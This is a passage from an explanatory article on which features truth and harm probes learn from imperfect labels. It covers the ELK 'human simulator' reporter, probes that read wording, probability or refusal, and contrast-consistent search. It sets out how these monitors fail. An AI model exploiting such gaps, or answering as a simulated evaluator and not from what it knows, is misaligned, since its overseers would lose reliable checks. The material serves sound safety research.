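# Which of several decodable features a model learns from weak truth or harm labels

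## The problem: several features fit the same imperfect labels

Developers often want a large language model to separate true statements from false ones, or harmful requests from harmless ones. They usually train it to do this on examples that people have labelled. On hard questions, labellers make systematic mistakes. For example, someone who believes a popular myth will mark it true every time it comes up. The labels then agree fairly well with the truth, very well with what the labeller believes, and perhaps also with how a sentence is worded. A model may carry information about all of these at once. Training rewards any of them that matches the labels, so a researcher can't tell from a good score alone which one the model has learned. A truth detector that has learned its builders' opinions will agree with them even when they are wrong, so it won't catch their mistakes.

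### Activations, directions and probes

As a language model processes a text, each layer of the network produces a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, for each word or word fragment. These vectors, the intermediate results of the model's computation, are its activations. One can picture each vector as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the vector has entries, so every statement the model processes corresponds to one or more points in that space.

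A direction is a fixed vector *w* in the same space as the model's activations. If *h* is the activation vector for a statement, the product *w·h* (the sum of the products of matching entries) projects *h* onto the direction and gives the statement a score. A linear probe is a classifier that computes *w·h + b*, where *b* is a constant, and outputs "true" if the result is above zero and "false" otherwise. To train one, a researcher runs the model on labelled statements, records the activations, and uses an algorithm to adjust *w* and *b* until the outputs fit the labels as well as possible. The language model itself does not change. If the probe then does well on new statements, the property is decodable, meaning that a linear probe can recover it from the activations.

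A model may not store a given concept along a single direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), cites the success of linear probes across many models as evidence that concepts are stored this way, along with experiments in which pushing activations along one direction changed a model's behaviour. It also lists counterexamples, such as features spread over several interacting subspaces, and treats linear representation as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. A linear probe's failure therefore does not prove that the information is missing.

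A successful probe doesn't show that a model uses the feature the probe finds, because a model can carry information that plays no part in its answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this with an existing truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, which they instructed to answer factual questions incorrectly. They broke the activations down into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They then ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to it. Twelve features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high in both flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27% of statements. Removing the same number that ranked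 high only in the probe's ranking flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When the researchers ranked the features on one half of the data and tested on the other, the difference between the first two groups remained but shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects and found mismatches in both directions between what a probe can decode and what affects the model's answer. In the last layer, a probe could accurately read the count from some places that no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, a probe recovered little from some places where swapping in activations from another input changed the answer.

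Decodability only makes a property one of those a model might learn. A decodable property is a candidate if it agrees with the labels often enough that a model could learn it from them.

### Weak labels

Training a probe leaves the language model unchanged, while in fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a smaller set of examples, adjusting its internal weights until its answers fit the labels. In both cases, the labels are the only guide to what the developers want. Weak labels come from a fallible source, such as a smaller model or a human who cannot judge every case.

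Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI built a test bed for this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a small model on correct answers, then fine-tuned a much larger model on the small model's predictions. They use the term weak-to-strong generalization for cases where the larger model becomes more accurate than the small one. This happened on many tasks, though the larger model usually fell well short of the accuracy it reaches when trained on correct labels.

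The large model could have learned to imitate the small one, errors included, since the training objective is to match the small model's labels. Or the training could have brought out an ability that the large model already had from pretraining, with the weak labels only indicating which ability the developers want. The second possibility requires the large model to have the relevant knowledge already. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) concludes from earlier work on probes and on models' confidence in their own answers that models often have such knowledge before their outputs reliably express it.

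Whether a model learns the truth from imperfect labels depends largely on the kind of errors they contain. A model can fit random errors only by memorising them one by one. Burns and colleagues point out that the errors in their weak labels are harder to deal with because they depend on the example. A feature that predicts the labels, including these errors, will fit them better than the truth does. They also warn that their experiments may make imitating the labeller's errors look easier to avoid than it will be. A large model is unlikely to already represent a small model's mistakes, but future models will probably represent human behaviour well, including human mistakes.

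A model can represent both an opinion and the fact it concerns. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) gave a 70-billion-parameter model film reviews, each with an added sentence stating what a character named Alice thought of it. The activations fell into groups by Alice's opinion and, within those groups, by whether the review was actually positive. Their prompts stated Alice's opinion, but an annotator's beliefs appear nowhere in the text, so a model would have to infer them from the labels or from what it has learned about people in general.

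### The argument of "Eliciting latent knowledge"

Before these experiments, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave a theoretical reason to expect this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that operates a vault guarding a diamond. At its core is a predictor, which takes camera footage and a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. Some plans lead to footage of a diamond safely on its pedestal because a thief has swapped in a fake or tampered with the camera. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent what the thief did, but the humans who watch the footage see nothing wrong.

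The obvious remedy is to attach a second output to the network, a reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the predictor's internal state. Humans train it on scenarios simple enough that they are sure of the answers, and hope that it also answers correctly in complicated ones. This training could produce two quite different reporters. The direct translator converts the predictor's own representation of the diamond into human terms. The human simulator uses only the predicted footage and the actions to work out what a human would conclude, and gives that as its answer. Both give the same answer wherever the human would be right, so their loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, is identical on the training set, and the data do not distinguish them.

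If the humans make mistakes in the training data, training favours the human simulator, which reproduces the mistakes, over the direct translator, which is penalised for answering correctly. Christiano and colleagues regard this as the lesser obstacle. They suggest penalising only answers that a human confidently judges wrong, training a critic to point out how a label might be mistaken, and rechecking the few examples that decide which of the two is learned. A learning procedure that already favoured the direct translator would also tolerate a small error rate. In their example, though, a learner that needs 10,000 examples to find the direct translator can tolerate only an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. Ordinary human judgements of truth or harm probably contain far more errors than that.

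Better labels rule out a reporter that imitates a worse labeller, but not one that imitates the better labeller. Suppose the person who operates the vault tampers with the camera on purpose and labels the footage herself. Training then penalizes a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, because it misses tampering that she knows about. Training doesn't penalize a reporter that reasons as well as human concepts allow, because that reporter would catch every trick a human operator could devise. It would still miss tricks that rest on physics no human understands.

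Christiano and colleagues think direct translation may well be the natural way for a trained reporter to answer, because the predictor has already worked out what is happening in the scene. They also describe conditions under which simulating human reasoning is simpler. When the predictor's model of the world is far more detailed than the human's, a direct translator has to specify how all that detail maps onto each human concept, whereas a model of human reasoning can stay small.

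Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove theorems that formalize the argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In one of their examples, a model learns from an engineer's labels whether code snippets are correct. Even if every training label is right, "predict correctness" and "predict the engineer's verdict" are both optimal in training, but they give different answers on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to catch. The theorems apply to robustly capable agents, which do as well as possible on the training objective under every shift in the data. If the evaluator's mistakes during training are learnable, every such agent simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training procedure that does not favor one such agent over another may still produce one that simulates the evaluator.

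The first theorem applies to an ideal learner that maximizes reward, and a real probe or fine-tuned model stops well short of that. The second shows only what may happen, and only for procedures with no preference between the two. Real training, however, favors some features because it finds them sooner than others. The argument establishes that the labels do not determine what a model learns, so we need to study which features training favors.

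### The same problem in numbers

A probe on activations serves as the reporter. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) makes this link explicit by using a probe to look for patterns in the activations that point to the truth even when the model's output is false.

Suppose an annotator labels 1,600 statements as true or false. She is right about 1,300 of them and wrong about 300. For instance, she believes that lightning never strikes the same place twice, and doesn't believe that a banana is botanically a berry. She also presses the wrong key on 2% of the statements, 26 times among the 1,300 and 6 times among the 300. The 6 wrong key presses among the 300 produce correct labels.

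| Statements | Number | Labels that match her opinion | Labels that match the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is right | 1,300 | 1,274 | 1,274 |
| She is wrong | 300 | 294 | 6 |
| All | 1,600 | 1,568 (98%) | 1,280 (80%) |

This example assumes that a model's activations encode both the truth and her opinion, and that a probe could read off either without error. That is generous, because a real model's best guess at the truth will miss some statements. Friedl and colleagues distinguish such a best guess from the truth itself. The two features predict the same label on the 1,300 statements that she gets right, so more data of that kind cannot separate them. The other 300 are disagreement cases, inputs on which the two features predict different labels. There the labels match her opinion 294 times and the truth 6 times. The labels as a whole therefore fit her opinion better, although which feature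 a model learns also depends on how quickly training picks up each one.

The standard check on a trained classifier is held-out accuracy, which is how often it matches the labels on data not used in training. This catches a classifier that has merely memorised its examples, but not one that has learned the annotator's opinions, because she labelled the held-out data as well. On a second batch of 1,600 statements in the same proportions, a classifier that follows her opinion scores 98% and one that follows the truth scores 80%. A researcher who chooses the higher score will therefore select the classifier that gets 300 statements wrong.

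The scores, 98% for opinion and 80% for truth, identify the candidate only if we already know how often the annotator is wrong, and in practice we don't know that. If she had been right about all 1,600 statements and still mislabeled 2% by accident, truth would also score 98%.

Even if the annotator's error rate is known, 80% agreement with her labels is ambiguous. Each time a learner contradicts her opinion, its chance of matching the label drops from 98% to 2%, whether it corrects one of her mistakes or adds a new one. If one learner contradicts her on exactly the 300 statements she got wrong, and another contradicts her on 300 she got right, 6 of which have a slip in the label, both match 1,280 labels. The first is right about all 1,600 statements and the second about 1,000. A larger held-out set would only measure the 80% more precisely. Telling the two learners apart requires correct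 answers from a source other than the annotator. To tell truth from opinion, those answers have to cover the 300 statements she got wrong, since truth and her opinion differ only there.

### A labeller who reacts to words

Labels for harm raise the same problem. A hurried labeller might mark a request as harmful whenever it contains an alarming word such as "kill", "bomb" or "poison". She will often be right, because many harmful requests do contain such words. But she will also flag "How to kill a Python process", a routine question about stopping a computer program, and mark a dangerous request as harmless if it uses mild language. A model trained on her labels could learn to detect either harmfulness or alarming words, and alarming words fit her labels better.

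Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes followed surface features of this sort even without such a labeller. They trained probes on the activations of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to separate collections of harmful requests from collections of ordinary ones. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out requests from the same collections, but between 0 and 43% on harmful requests from two collections outside the training data.

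To see what the probes had learned, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request but keep the sentence frame, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classed only 8–37% of these requests as harmless. After a further rewrite that also changed the phrasing, they were correct on 83–100%. They wrongly flagged 40–80% of harmless questions that contained alarming vocabulary. A simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases performed nearly as well as the probes on the original held-out data.

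The labels in these experiments were correct, since the harmful collections do consist of harmful requests. But phrasing and vocabulary coincided with the label in the training collections, just as the human's verdict coincides with the truth in the easy vault scenarios, and the probes learned these shallower features. The hurried labeller would make this worse, because her labels match the word list even on requests where it is wrong.

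## Listing the candidates: what a truth or harm probe may be reading

Properties other than vocabulary and phrasing can also match a label. For truth, researchers have looked at how probable a text is, whether it contains the word "not", what people of a given period believed, and whether the model has any information about the subject. Each of these matches the truth labels on some collections of statements but not others.

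### How probable the text is

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Multiplying the probabilities of the words in a statement gives the probability of the statement, and researchers usually work with its logarithm, the log probability. People write "Paris is in France" far more often than "Paris is in Poland", so simple true statements tend to be more probable than false ones. A probe that separates true statements from false ones well may be reading only log probability.

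To test this, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built collections of short statements from fixed templates, one about which country a city is in and another about what a Spanish word means. Each country appears about as often in false city statements as in true ones, so a probe could not succeed by learning that sentences ending in "China" are usually true. They then measured the correlation between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B, an open model from Meta, gives each statement. The correlation, which ranges from −1 (perfect disagreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), was .85 for cities and .95 for Spanish words. When they inserted "not" into the same statements, it became −.63 and −.89. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although the resulting sentence is false.

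A probe that reads log probability would therefore do well on the plain statements and get most of the negated ones wrong. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on probability directly. They had LLaMA-13B generate 10,000 passages of ordinary, nonfactual text, ended each with either the word the model ranked most likely or the one it ranked 100th, and labeled the passages by which ending they had. One passage in the unlikely group is a programming question that ends "I have installed python 3.7 together". Probes trained on this "likely" dataset were accurate on the Spanish words, as the .95 correlation between truth and probability there would predict. They did worse than chance on other datasets, especially where truth and probability disagree.

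Probes trained on city statements both with and without "not" generalized better to other collections than probes trained only on the plain statements. Most of the gain was on negated statements about Spanish words. A probe that reads only probability could not have fitted the mixed training set, because the more probable statements are usually true in the plain half and false in the negated half.

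The negated statements are stronger evidence than the generated passages. A "likely" label depends on a single word at the end of a web-like text, and a probe that detects an odd last word may not measure how plausible a claim is as a whole. In the same paper, probes trained on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", reached over 95% accuracy on the Spanish words in the larger models. This shows transfer to a very different subject, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because a probe that tracks probability would also score well on the Spanish words.

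Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the directions affect the model's answers. They gave the model two labelled examples and then a Spanish-word statement to mark TRUE or FALSE. While the model processed the statement, they added a direction to its activations or subtracted it. They scored the effect so that 0 means no change and 1 means the model called false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally does true ones, or the reverse. The table gives the results for directions computed as the difference between the two classes' average activations.

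| Data that supplied the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements | .77 | .90 | .58 | .89 |
| City statements with and without "not" | .85 | .97 | .81 | .95 |
| "Likely" passages | .70 | .54 | .68 | .27 |

The direction from the "likely" passages changed the answers considerably, although those passages have nothing to do with facts. Marks and Tegmark suspect this is because truth and probability nearly coincide on the Spanish words, but they leave open why a direction that classifies so badly has such a large effect on the answers. With logistic regression, the standard method for fitting a linear probe, the "likely" direction had much less effect (.05 and .08 in the smaller model, .18 and .46 in the larger). So probability does not explain what the truth probes can classify, but it may still influence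 how the model answers.

### Negation and the truth of the underlying claim

Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones by a model's activations, using only affirmative sentences (those without a "not"). The network failed when Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on negated sentences in *Still no lie detector for language models*. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), who set out to explain this failure in *Truth is Universal*, report that Levinstein and Herrmann concluded the network had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not beyond it.

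Bürger and colleagues took six sets of affirmative statements on topics such as chemical symbols, animal classes and inventors' home countries, and made a negated copy of each. They recorded the activations of LLaMA3-8B at the last word fragment of each statement and approximated each activation vector as

*μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P*

Here *μ* is the average activation for the topic, *τ* is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They then solved for the vectors *t_G* and *t_P* that bring this sum closest to the recorded activations. Because *t_G* is multiplied only by *τ*, it points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. Because *t_P* is also multiplied by *p*, it points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones. Bürger and colleagues call *t_G* the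 general truth direction and *t_P* the polarity-sensitive one.

They measured each direction by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 0 means that every pair is in the wrong order. On topics left out of the fitting, the general direction *t_G* scored close to 1 on both affirmative and negated statements, while *t_P* scored close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. *t_G* also generalized to statements joined by "and" or "or" and to German translations. Gemma and Mistral models showed the same two-dimensional pattern.

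The polarity-sensitive direction *t_P* tracks the product *τ·p*, so it scores the claim that remains when the "not" is taken out. "Paris is not in France" is false (*τ* = −1) and negated (*p* = −1), which gives +1, the same as for "Paris is in France". Marks and Tegmark similarly suggested that a model might encode "close association", such as that between Beijing and China. Probability behaves much the same way on these templates, since "France" is the likeliest country after both "Paris is in" and "Paris is not in". The experiments show that a feature of this kind exists, but not whether it is association, probability or the truth of the underlying claim.

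The formula also explains when a probe will fail. A probe that takes the difference between the average true and the average false activation, using affirmative statements only, finds a direction proportional to *t_G + t_P*. Relative to the topic average, a negated statement has the activation *τ·(t_G − t_P)*. Projecting that onto the probe's direction gives

*τ·(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)*

where the bars denote the length of a vector. If *t_G* is longer, the probe still ranks negated statements correctly, though with a smaller margin than affirmative ones. If the two vectors are equally long, the scores carry no information, and if *t_P* is longer the ranking reverses. In LLaMA3-8B, Bürger and colleagues found that negated statements did not separate well along the affirmative direction, which is what the formula gives when the lengths are similar.

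Marks and Tegmark had seen this whole range within one model. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction separating true from false city statements was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions became perpendicular in later layers and lined up later still. For statements that one number is larger than another and statements that one is smaller, the directions were opposite in the 13-billion-parameter model and shared in the 70-billion-parameter one. They read this as a progression in which the model first computes something like association, and truth becomes more salient only later or only at a larger scale. A feature is more salient when it accounts for more of the variation in the activations, which makes it easier for a learner to find.

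Researchers dispute whether Levinstein and Herrmann's result comes from a flaw in the probe or in the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute it to the model in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They trained four types of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions, in eight Llama models of increasing ability. The probes failed on all six topics in both versions of Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. From the Llama-2-13B chat model upwards, the type of probe made almost no difference. Probes trained on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 with the real weights. The structure therefore comes from the model's training, not from the probes.

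However, Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. A probe that ranks a true statement above a false one 55% of the time would pass, but it would be too unreliable to detect falsehoods. Their trend across models is still informative, and it fits the formula if *t_G* grows relative to *t_P* in more capable models. But Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion still holds in the narrower sense that, in a model where both features are salient, affirmative statements alone do not determine which one a probe follows.

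### Task, layer and conversation format

Bürger and colleagues also built a lie detector from their directions. It reached 94% accuracy on lies the model told in realistic scenarios, although they had fitted it only on simple factual statements. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, later found that such directions depend strongly on the layer, emerging in earlier layers for factual statements and in later ones for reasoning tasks. Even a simple instruction to judge whether a statement is correct changed the geometry and affected how well the probes generalized. When the instructions prescribe a particular answer, that answer is also a candidate for what the probe reads.

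The position of the lie also matters. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes transfer well between short conversations that end on a lie, but poorly to longer ones in which the lie comes earlier. In the short conversations, "the last claim is false" and "this conversation contains a lie" fit the labels equally well, so a probe may have learned either. Adding a fixed phrase to the end of every conversation improved the transfer significantly. This suggests that the information about the earlier lie is still present, and that some of the failure comes from where the researcher takes the activations.

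### What people believe

Statements about cities and translations can't separate truth from common belief, because most people who have a view on them are right. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their data does not distinguish truth from the features "commonly believed" and "verifiable".

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used false claims from the history of science and ideas that people once believed. They chose 15 historical characters: ten real people, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five generic types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they had a language model write 120 "era-believed" statements, which are false but which the character would probably have accepted, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. The model also wrote 120 "era-false" statements per character, which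 are false statements on matching topics that the character would have rejected.

A linear probe separated the era-believed statements from the era-false ones with 95.2% accuracy. Sturgeon and colleagues compared its direction with that of a truth probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's data. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, was −0.003. That is closer to zero than expected for two random directions. The truth probe's average score was +0.41 for statements that are true today and that the character would have accepted, −1.10 for era-believed statements and −0.97 for era-false ones, so the errors of a period scored no higher than other falsehoods.

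This is good evidence that the truth probe does not read the beliefs of the period. The evidence that the other probe reads belief is weaker, because the researchers' prompt asked for superseded theories and genuine misconceptions in the era-believed group, but for a mixture that included fabricated historical claims in the era-false group. A probe that separates old theories from fabrications would also score highly. A right angle between two directions also does not determine which of them a learner will follow when a weak labeller's answers fit both.

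The character a model plays has some influence on the truth probe. When a prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to act as one of the historical figures, truth scores fell for every category of statement, but by only 0.91 for era-believed statements compared with 1.88 for era-false ones. Fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character widened the gap, with falls of 0.07 and 1.67. The era-believed statements, which are the period's errors, still did not score close to true statements. On a scale where 0 is the model's average false statement and 1 its average true one, fine-tuning raised them by only 0.05. When challenged, the fine-tuned models stood by these claims only 14.2% of the time.

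Sturgeon and colleagues compared this with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more broadly. After this training, false statements that deny or excuse historical atrocities rose by 0.28 on the same scale. The truth direction also turned, and a probe fitted to the retrained model had a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with the original, compared with 0.97 after the character fine-tuning. Because changing a model can change what a probe measures, they fitted new probes to the models they had fine-tuned.

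### Statements the model has no information about

Truth labels divide statements into true and false, but a model may have learned nothing that bears on a given claim. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, made such claims by inventing names that are unlikely to occur in a model's training data, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They mixed these "neither" statements with true and false ones about cities, medicines and word meanings, and tested 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters.

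Several of the probes that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested had learned only from true and false statements, including Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-averages probe and the detector from Bürger and colleagues. To let these probes answer "neither", they added conformal prediction, which turns a score into a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. They counted the answer as "neither" if the set did not contain exactly one of "true" and "false". Even so, the probes often confidently classified statements about invented places and drugs as true or false, and they transferred poorly to other subjects. A method that learned separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither", and that used every word of a statement instead of only the last, did better on both counts.

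The directions for "true" and "false" from this method were not opposites. A measure of how many dimensions the pair occupies was 1.93 out of a possible 2. Opposite directions would lie on a single axis and give a value near 1. A statement can therefore move away from "true" without moving an equal distance towards "false".

Lack of information becomes a candidate when a labeller marks as false every claim about a place or medicine she has never heard of. Much of what is obscure to her will also be obscure to the model, so a probe trained on her labels may learn to detect obscurity. Correct labels can also cause problems when they reflect knowledge the model lacks. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model with no training data about Bissau has no basis for encoding it as false, and the probe still has to fit the label.

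A "neither" probe might be reading unusual spelling, another wording feature, because invented names such as "Staakess" and "Marbate" are also strange strings of letters. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that their invented statements need further validation as stand-ins for real gaps in a model's knowledge, and suggest using facts newer than the model's training data.

### What a harm probe may be reading

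Harm labels correlate with several properties other than harm. Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest vocabulary and sentence frames as candidates, and their results are also compatible with a probe that reads topic. If the harmful requests in a training collection are mostly about weapons and hacking, a probe may learn to detect those subjects instead of harm. It would then miss a request for help with blackmail and flag a historian's question about how a siege cannon worked.

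Offensiveness is another candidate, since labellers may react to tone. A request for an insulting poem about a rival football team is rude but harmless, while a polite question about how to slip something into a colleague's drink is dangerous. If labellers mark rude text as harmful, their labels would fit offensiveness better than harm, just as the hurried labeller's labels fit her list of alarming words better.

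The model's tendency to refuse is a different sort of candidate, because it depends on the model as well as the text. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, so a model has to compute, at some point, whether it will decline. *Refusal in language models is mediated by a single direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) reports that one direction in a model's activations controls this behavior. On most requests refusal agrees with harm, but they differ when a model refuses to explain how to kill a Python process or answers a dangerous request framed as fiction. A harm probe that reads refusal would be a poor safeguard, because it would miss the harmful requests that the model wrongly answers, which are the ones a developer most needs it to catch.

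Truth and moral approval can also be confounded. In their work on emergent misalignment, Sturgeon and colleagues had a model write pairs of opposed statements in categories such as violence, crime and betrayal, and told it that the "true" statement should be the factually correct or morally good stance. One pair contrasts a condemnation of torture with the claim that torture is a legitimate way to obtain intelligence. They report that a linear truth probe separated the "true" statements from the "false" ones with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.99. In pairs like the one on torture, most people would also approve of the statement labelled true, so a high AUROC on them doesn't show whether the probe reads truth or approval.

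### How many candidates to expect

Researchers can name each candidate so far and think of a test for it, but a model might also encode combinations of features that nobody would think to name. One is the exclusive or (XOR) of two features, which holds when exactly one of them does. For example, a statement has the XOR of "is true" and "mentions a banana" if it is true and doesn't mention a banana, or if it is false and mentions one.

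If a model encodes two features only along their own separate directions, a linear probe cannot decode their XOR. The four combinations of the features form the corners of a square. A straight line can cut off any one corner, so a probe can pick out the statements that have both features, or those that have neither. Statements with exactly one of the features sit at opposite corners, and no straight line separates these from the other two. For a linear probe to decode the XOR, the model has to encode it along a third direction.

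*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a forum post from early 2024, tests a claim by the AI researcher Rohin Shah. Shah had said that if a language model encodes two features linearly, it will tend to encode their XOR linearly too, even where the XOR has no apparent use. The experiments were meant to disprove this claim but supported it.

If this holds widely, it creates a problem for probes even when the training labels are perfect. Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on statements about geography. On that data, the XOR of "is true" and "is about geography" is true exactly when a statement is false, so with its sign reversed it fits the labels as well as truth does. A difference-of-averages probe will mix the two directions in proportion to their strength. On statements about other subjects, the XOR part of the probe's score changes sign and counts against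 the truth part, as with negation. If the two directions are equally strong, the probe drops to chance on those statements. If truth is twice as strong, the probe still gets the right answer, but its margin shrinks from 4 + 1 to 4 − 1, or by 40%.

There are too many possible combinations of features to rule out one at a time. A thousand features have 499,500 pairs, each with its own XOR. If combinations of any number of features count, the total is about 2 to the power of 1,000, and no activation vector could hold them all. According to the post, there is no practical way to vary the training data with respect to every combination, and one mostly has to hope that these directions are too faint to matter.

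One of the commenters, who had worked on the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues, argued that a model has basic features, which it computes because they help to predict text, and derived ones, such as most XORs, which are less salient by default. Some derived features may be by-products. If the parts of the network that compute one feature behave slightly differently when another is present, a probe can pick up that difference even if the model doesn't use it. Others may exist because a model computes many combinations early on, before it has enough context to tell which ones it will need. The commenter also pointed out that if XORs were as salient as basic features, probes would fail to generalize far more often than they do.

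The author agreed that the strange combinations are probably not very salient, but held that they still weaken probes somewhat, as the 40% loss of margin illustrates. The two also agreed that a feature such as "true according to Alice" counts as ordinary, since tracking what each person thinks helps a model predict text about people. The author considered such features manageable, but not arbitrary combinations of features.

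On this evidence, far fewer candidates matter than there are decodable features, because most combinations of features are too weakly represented for a learner to select them. The exceptions are combinations that help the model predict text. Negation is the clearest case. The truth of a negated statement is the XOR of the truth of the underlying claim and the presence of "not", and a model has to compute this to continue such sentences sensibly. The polarity-sensitive direction that Bürger and colleagues found is strong enough to mislead a probe trained only on affirmative statements.

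## Searching without labels finds the most salient feature

Imperfect labels can reward the wrong feature, so a researcher might instead search the activations, without labels, for a feature that behaves as truth should. For example, a truth feature shouldn't classify both a claim and its negation as true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS), which did well on standard benchmarks. Later work found that the consistency rule excludes hardly any features, and that CCS and similar methods usually find whichever feature is most salient. A learner trained on weak labels may also settle on the more salient of two features if the labels fit both equally well.

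### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS starts from yes/no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?". The researcher turns each question into a contrast pair by adding "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, then runs the language model on both texts and records the activations at the end of each. One text in each pair is true and the other is false, but the method has no information about which is which.

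The two texts also differ more obviously, since one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe that detected only this last word would pass every test that CCS applies. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. After this normalization, the two groups have the same average and no longer form separate clusters.

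They then train a linear probe and pass its score through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Call the result *p⁺* for the "Yes" text and *p⁻* for the "No" text. If these are the probabilities that each text is true, they should add up to 1, and one of them should be close to 0. The loss for one question measures how far the probe is from this:

*(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²*

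The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, so a probe that outputs 0.5 for every text would minimize it. The confidence term, on the right, is the square of the smaller output, so a probe that outputs 0 for every text would minimize it. Neither probe minimizes the sum of the two terms. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, two outputs of 0.5 give 0.25, and outputs of 1 and 0 give the minimum of 0. Burns and colleagues train the probe ten times and keep the run with the lowest average loss.

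To answer a question, Burns and colleagues average *p⁺* and *1 − p⁻* and check whether the result is above 0.5. This sorts the questions into two groups, but the loss does not determine which group is "Yes", because a probe that outputs 1 for every false text and 0 for every true one also has a loss of zero. They score both possibilities against the correct answers and report the higher accuracy, so a reported accuracy can never be below 50%. They suggest a way to tell which group is which without labels, provided the model can evaluate statements joined by "and". If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement, and whichever group the probe puts that statement in is the false one.

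### What the method achieved

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, for tasks such as judging whether a review is positive and answering questions about a passage. They compared CCS with the models' own answers, corrected for any general preference for one answer over the other. They left one model out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, the models' own answers 67.2%, and logistic regression trained on the correct labels 83.7%. CCS accuracy also varied less with the phrasing of the question, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the models' own answers.

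In one test of CCS, a series of absurd answers came before each question, for example that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is only weak evidence that the activations hold the truth when the output doesn't, because most of the other models hardly reacted to the absurd answers. Correct answers in the same position also had a similar effect, so the extra text may have confused UnifiedQA more than it led the model to answer falsely.

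Burns and colleagues also tried a method with no logical rule. They took the difference between the two normalized activations in each pair and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Classifying the questions by which side of zero they fell on along that direction gave 70.1% accuracy, almost the same as CCS. They took this as a sign that truth is a salient feature and therefore easy to find.

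Scott Emmons (2023) instead argued from the same figures that the contrast pairs drive the performance of CCS and that its consistency loss may matter little, since PCA is roughly 97 to 98% as effective. Experiments by Farquhar and colleagues largely support his view. CCS and PCA gave the same answers more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would. On the model they studied most, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, k-means clustering (which groups points by distance) did about as well as CCS and varied less between runs.

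If PCA explains most of the result, CCS searches for the largest systematic difference between the two texts in a pair. It finds truth when truth is that difference, as is often the case on simple benchmarks.

### Any yes/no feature satisfies the loss

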